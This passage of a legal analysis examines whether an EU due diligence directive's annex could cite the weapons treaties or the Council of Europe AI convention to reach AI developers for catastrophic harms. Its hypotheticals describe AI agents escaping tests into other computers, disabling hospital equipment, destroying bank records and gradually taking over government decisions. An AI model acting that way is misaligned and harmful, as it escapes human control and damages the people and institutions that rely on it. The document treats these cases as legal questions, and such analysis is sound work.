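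The reference probably would not raise the chance much, because Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention is narrow. It forbids states to help "any State, group of States or international organizations" acquire biological weapons, according to the text reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. A terrorist group is none of these, although UNODA's summary of the article says "anyone". The article also bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", and the member states have agreed at review conferences that this includes recipients below the level of the state. But that ban covers agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. A developer whose model answers questions about a pathogen transfers information, which is hard to describe as any of these.

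The CWC would help an authority more, since it forbids assisting "anyone" in "any way". A reference to that ban would describe fairly well the role of a developer whose model helped someone make nerve gas. The law would then be clearer for chemical weapons than for biological ones, although an engineered disease could kill far more people because it spreads by itself.

Under either treaty, an authority would again face the problem that assistance usually implies knowledge. A state that helps another state break international law is normally responsible only if it knows the circumstances. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, which all member states have joined, a government must refuse an arms transfer if it "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or war crimes. The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism makes it a crime to teach someone to make weapons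 only if the teacher knows the student means to use the skill for terrorism. Amnesty International and its partners, who wanted wide duties for companies, also warned that companies that "knowingly assist" war crimes could be liable.

The developer of a general-purpose model rarely knows which users are dangerous. If its monitoring flags an account that keeps asking how to make anthrax spores easier to inhale, and the developer leaves the account open, a court could find that it knew enough or had chosen not to know. But most of the useful precautions, such as testing the model and training it to refuse, come before any user looks suspicious.

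A reference to the weapons treaties could make the authority's case harder by giving the developer a new argument. At present, the authority can rely on substantial help and foreseeable deaths, and recital 45, which covers a company that "substantially facilitates" harm by a business partner, doesn't mention knowledge. If the annex also cited a ban on assisting weapons programmes, the developer would argue that this specific rule showed what kind of help counts, and therefore excluded help given without knowledge. The authority should be able to defeat that argument by replying that the annex introduces its examples with "is not restricted to" and that the Commission has no power to narrow an entry by adding a reference.

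Weapons treaties would add almost nothing on loss of control. An AI agent that disables a hospital's equipment is not a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and no treaty in force bans autonomous weapons, so the Commission has no treaty to cite. The UN Human Rights Committee went further in General Comment 36. It took the view that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon. An authority could apply the same burden to a company that builds such weapons, because the right to life is already on the directive's list. Extending it to an AI office assistant that unexpectedly breaks into other computers would be harder, because the assistant was not designed to kill.

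### How EU finance rules name weapons

EU lawmakers have already named weapons in the law on sustainable investment. Investment firms must disclose what share of their money is in companies that make or sell "controversial weapons". The European Commission's December 2025 notice defines these as anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. It leaves out nuclear weapons on the grounds that only three EU countries, Austria, Ireland and Malta, had signed the treaty that bans them. To describe its activities as environmentally sustainable under the EU's classification, a company must also have due diligence procedures that would reveal any involvement in making or selling controversial weapons.

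The rules for climate benchmarks, the indices that some investment funds follow, now use the term "prohibited weapons" for the same four categories. Index providers must exclude companies involved with these weapons. A weapon counts as prohibited if it is banned by a convention that a majority of member states have joined. The directive's test is much stricter, because it requires all member states to have joined. According to the notice, only 19 had ratified the convention on cluster munitions, and five had announced plans to leave the convention on mines. Under the directive's test, only biological and chemical weapons would remain.

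Copying the phrase "controversial weapons" into the annex would not make the directive cover catastrophic harm from AI, because the finance rules that use the phrase apply to companies that make or sell the weapons, and AI developers do neither. The phrase works well for investors, who need to know whether a company produces cluster bombs and can usually find out, but it does not address whether a chatbot gave substantial help to a poisoner.

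The Commission wrote the notice to discourage investors from avoiding defence companies, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made rearmament a priority. Governments might therefore be wary of adding weapons treaties to the annex. Their objection would be weak for the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which no European company may lawfully make, but stronger for the NPT, since France has nuclear weapons and French companies help build them.

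The notice also points out that, in the first set of EU sustainability reporting standards, the standard on consumers leaves out "any unlawful use or misuse" of a company's products by the people who buy them. This would interest an AI developer more than the definition of weapons, because the developer could cite it as evidence that EU law does not expect companies to answer for criminals. An authority could draw the opposite conclusion, since the reporting standards govern what a company must publish, not what it must prevent, and their drafters thought misuse had to be expressly excluded. The directive has no such exclusion for a company's own operations.

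## Could the Council of Europe's AI convention be added?

The other obvious candidate is a treaty about AI itself, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The Council has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. Eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan, joined the negotiations as observers. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

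### What the convention requires

The convention's obligations fall on governments. Each party must take measures to ensure that activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The lifecycle runs from a system's design to its retirement, including testing and operation, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

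Articles 4 to 13 contain general duties and principles. Governments must protect democratic institutions, respect human dignity and autonomy, provide for transparency and oversight, ensure that someone is accountable for harm, prevent discrimination and protect personal data. They must also promote the reliability of AI systems. The drafters kept these principles general so that each government could fit them into its own legal system.

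The chapter on remedies is more concrete. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected must have enough information to contest its decisions and a way to complain to an authority. Governments should also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

Article 16, on risk management, is the part of the convention most similar to the directive. Governments must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for how severe and likely the risks are, continue throughout an AI system's lifecycle and, where appropriate, require testing before the system is first used.

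Article 16(4) also obliges each government to assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI. But the government decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it may choose a milder measure. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks.

The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a voluntary method for these assessments, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. Its users study the context in which a system will work, consult the people it may affect, and judge possible harms by scale, scope, reversibility and probability. They then write a plan to reduce the harms and revisit it as the system changes. The directive's criteria for judging harms are similar, so a developer could use much of the same analysis for both.

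The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. This second exemption is only for AI activities that protect a country, so a developer could not avoid the convention just by calling a biological attack a threat to national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A test would probably lose this exemption if an agent could escape from it into other people's computers.

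Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Article 3(1)(b), the most important provision for AI developers, covers all other companies. It lets each government either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

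### One ratification so far

The EU signed the convention on the first day it was open for signature. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National ministers approved the convention on 21 April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a meeting in Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

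Nobody else had ratified the convention by late October 2026. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but no EU member states.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so the convention could not enter into force before February 2027. The directive requires only that a treaty be ratified, but the Commission would have trouble defending a reference to one that did not yet bind anyone.

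### A treaty the member states may not ratify

The member states are missing from the list because the EU decided to join alone. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that "only the Union should become a party". The EU has exclusive power to conclude a treaty that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act, and the ministers agreed.

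The Commission may add only treaties "ratified by all Member States" to the annex. Read literally, this condition excludes the AI convention for as long as the member states have no power to ratify it. They lost that power because the EU had already passed a detailed law on AI, and the same could happen with any treaty that overlaps with EU law. Somewhat perversely, the more the EU legislates on a danger, the harder it becomes for the Commission to add a treaty on that danger to the annex.

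The Commission could reply that, under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements concluded by the EU bind its institutions and member states, so all 27 governments will have to respect the convention under EU law once it is in force. If the ratification condition is meant to keep out treaties that some member states have not accepted, a treaty that binds them all arguably satisfies that purpose. The EU also claims to represent 27 countries in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention, and wants 27 votes there.

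This reply has two weaknesses. Each state ratifies treaties individually, and lawmakers who knew that the EU also concludes treaties could have added "or by the Union". The condition also gives every government a veto, whereas ministers approve a treaty like this one by qualified majority, so the EU can bind a government that voted against it. A court would probably prefer the literal reading, since the Commission has only the powers lawmakers gave it. Parliament and the Council could solve this by changing a few words in the directive.

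The member states might still ratify the convention if the other parties refuse to give the EU 27 votes. In that case, according to the Council of the European Union, the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the EU. This would make it possible to meet the literal condition that every member state ratify. But the parties have 12 months from the convention's entry into force to agree on voting rules, so the answer might not come until 2028. The 27 national ratifications that would have to follow are unlikely to be finished before the directive's duties apply in July 2029.

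### Is it about the same subject as a listed treaty?

Even if the Commission overcame the ratification problem, it could add the whole convention to the annex's list of human rights treaties only if the convention covered "the same subject matter" as a treaty already listed, such as the ICCPR. The explanatory report connects the convention's article on privacy with Article 17 of the ICCPR, and its article on remedies with Article 2. It also describes the convention as a way of applying the parties' existing human rights obligations to AI. That may satisfy a loose reading of the condition.

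A company would answer that the convention also protects democracy and the rule of law, and that its most detailed provisions are about managing a technology. It could also cite the opening words of Article 3(2)(c) in the European Union's current text, which tie this power to developments in "the relevant international fora concerning the instruments listed". The listed treaties come from the United Nations and the International Labour Organization, and the Council of Europe supervises none of them.

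Where the convention protects the same rights as the ICCPR, it covers the same subject, but listing it in the annex would add no rights. If the Commission instead relied on something the ICCPR does not protect, such as the separation of powers, it would be adding a new subject, which is a political choice for lawmakers.

Citing a single article under Article 3(2)(a) would be easier. Article 11 of the convention, on privacy and personal data, falls well within the annex's existing entry on privacy, although the ratification condition would still apply. The reference could help if an AI agent broke into a computer holding personal data. If the developer objected that the entry on privacy lacks the example of the security guards, an authority could reply that Article 11 expressly protects privacy from activities in an AI system's lifecycle, including testing.

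Article 16 would be harder to link to the right to life, because it applies equally to every human right and requires governments to set up a system of risk management, which a company cannot do.

### What would an entry change?

Listing the whole convention would matter mainly through the residual clause, which covers unlisted rights if they are "enshrined in" a listed treaty. The AI convention contains hardly any such rights. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, none of the convention's provisions is meant "to create new human rights or human rights obligations". They mostly begin with "Each Party shall" and set out duties for the parties, whereas the ICCPR recognises every human being's right to life.

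Article 4 of the convention relies on human rights that are enshrined elsewhere. It requires AI activities to be consistent with obligations to protect human rights "as enshrined in applicable international law" and in national law.

Adding the AI convention would probably not help people whose savings an AI agent has destroyed. An authority might argue that listing it would bring a right to property into the directive, because its preamble mentions the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols, one of which protects property. But the preamble is only "mindful" of these treaties, and a court would be unlikely to accept that mentioning them enshrines every right in them.

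The convention most plausibly creates rights of its own in its procedural rules. If governments must give people enough information to contest an AI system's decision, those people arguably have a right to that information. Such a right could help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, but not the victims of an epidemic.

| Case | Closest provision of the convention | What listing the convention would add |
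|---|---|---|
| A model helps an attacker make a pathogen | Article 16, on risk management | No right beyond the right to life, and no rule against helping attackers |
| An agent disables hospital equipment | Article 12, on reliability | No new right, but some guidance on safe design |
| An agent destroys bank records | Article 4, on human rights | No right to property |
| An AI system gradually takes over a government's decisions | Article 5, on democracy | A description of the harm, but no new right |

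In the biological case, the convention does little to settle whether releasing the model is an abuse of the right to life. The misuse that concerns the preamble is repression, surveillance and censorship, and it mentions human health only among "wider risks". Under Article 16, governments must also take account of a system's "intended use", and the developer would say it never intended its model to design pathogens. An authority could answer that Article 16 covers the risks posed by AI systems in general, and that intended use is only one of several things to consider. Even if the authority won that argument, it would have shown only that the developer should assess the danger, and would still need to show that the release was an abuse.

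The convention is a better match for loss of control, especially where nobody dies. Article 5 protects the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report's comments on this article, democracy depends on people's capacity to affect the decisions others make on their behalf. Citizens lose this capacity if their government hands its decisions to an AI system and cannot take them back.

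Article 5(1) of the convention is about people using AI to undermine institutions, but a government can lose control of an AI system without anyone having that aim. Article 5(2) is wider because it protects democratic processes from AI activities in general. However, neither paragraph gives anyone a right, and the directive counts only impacts on persons that result from the abuse of a right.

An authority would therefore still need the ICCPR's right to political participation, though listing the AI convention might help slightly. The residual clause requires an abuse to impair an interest protected in the listed treaties, but it does not expressly require the right and the interest to come from the same treaty. An authority could combine the ICCPR right with the AI convention's interest in working democratic institutions, but it would still have to show that a company can abuse that right.

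### Using the convention without listing it

The convention may be more useful for interpreting the entries already in the annex. In *Commission v Germany* (1996), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU legislation must, as far as possible, be interpreted consistently with treaties the EU has concluded. It does not matter here that the member states have not ratified the convention themselves. This rule is a firmer basis for using the convention than the "additional standards" in recital 33 of the directive. But until the convention enters into force, it does not bind the EU, and an authority could cite it only as evidence of what governments have agreed.

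A developer would object that Article 3 of the Council's decision requires the EU to carry out the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The decision's preamble gives examples of that other law, such as the rules on data protection, discrimination and product liability, and does not mention the due diligence directive. But these are only examples, and a directive on companies' human rights impacts is hard to dismiss as irrelevant. An authority that uses a treaty to interpret an unclear word is also not necessarily implementing that treaty.

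The convention would help most in interpreting the unclear word "abuse" when a developer claims that its AI agent's acts were not abuse by anyone. Article 9 requires governments to ensure accountability for adverse impacts from AI activities. According to the explanatory report, people should be able to trace actions back "to specific individuals or entities". This counts against an interpretation under which no one is responsible for what an uncontrolled agent does.

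The report also gives some idea of what control means. Where AI systems make or substantially inform decisions that affect human rights, it suggests human oversight, a system that responds to its human operator and, where appropriate, built-in constraints that the system cannot override. An authority could use this passage to explain what "control" requires in the annex's example of the security guards. But the passage was written with decisions about individuals in mind, and the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. A court could find it helpful but would not have to follow it.

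The convention covers precautions against misuse by outsiders more fully than responsibility for it. Article 16 supports the view that a developer should test a model before release and again after major changes. An authority could cite the article when deciding whether the developer took appropriate measures, but only after establishing that the directive covers the harm.

A developer could not easily use the convention to narrow the directive, because Articles 21 and 22 of the convention preserve existing human rights protections and allow each party to grant wider protection. An authority could therefore cite the convention with less risk than it would take in citing the weapons treaties.

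The convention could also become more specific. The Conference of the Parties may recommend how to interpret it. These recommendations will not be binding, but the parties should take them into account in good faith. The preamble allows for further treaties on particular issues. A protocol against giving substantial help to people planning mass killings would address the main dispute in the biological case. The EU would have to decide afresh whether its member states could join such a protocol. If the protocol overlapped with the AI Act as heavily as the convention does, the member states probably could not join, and the Commission would face the same problem with ratification.
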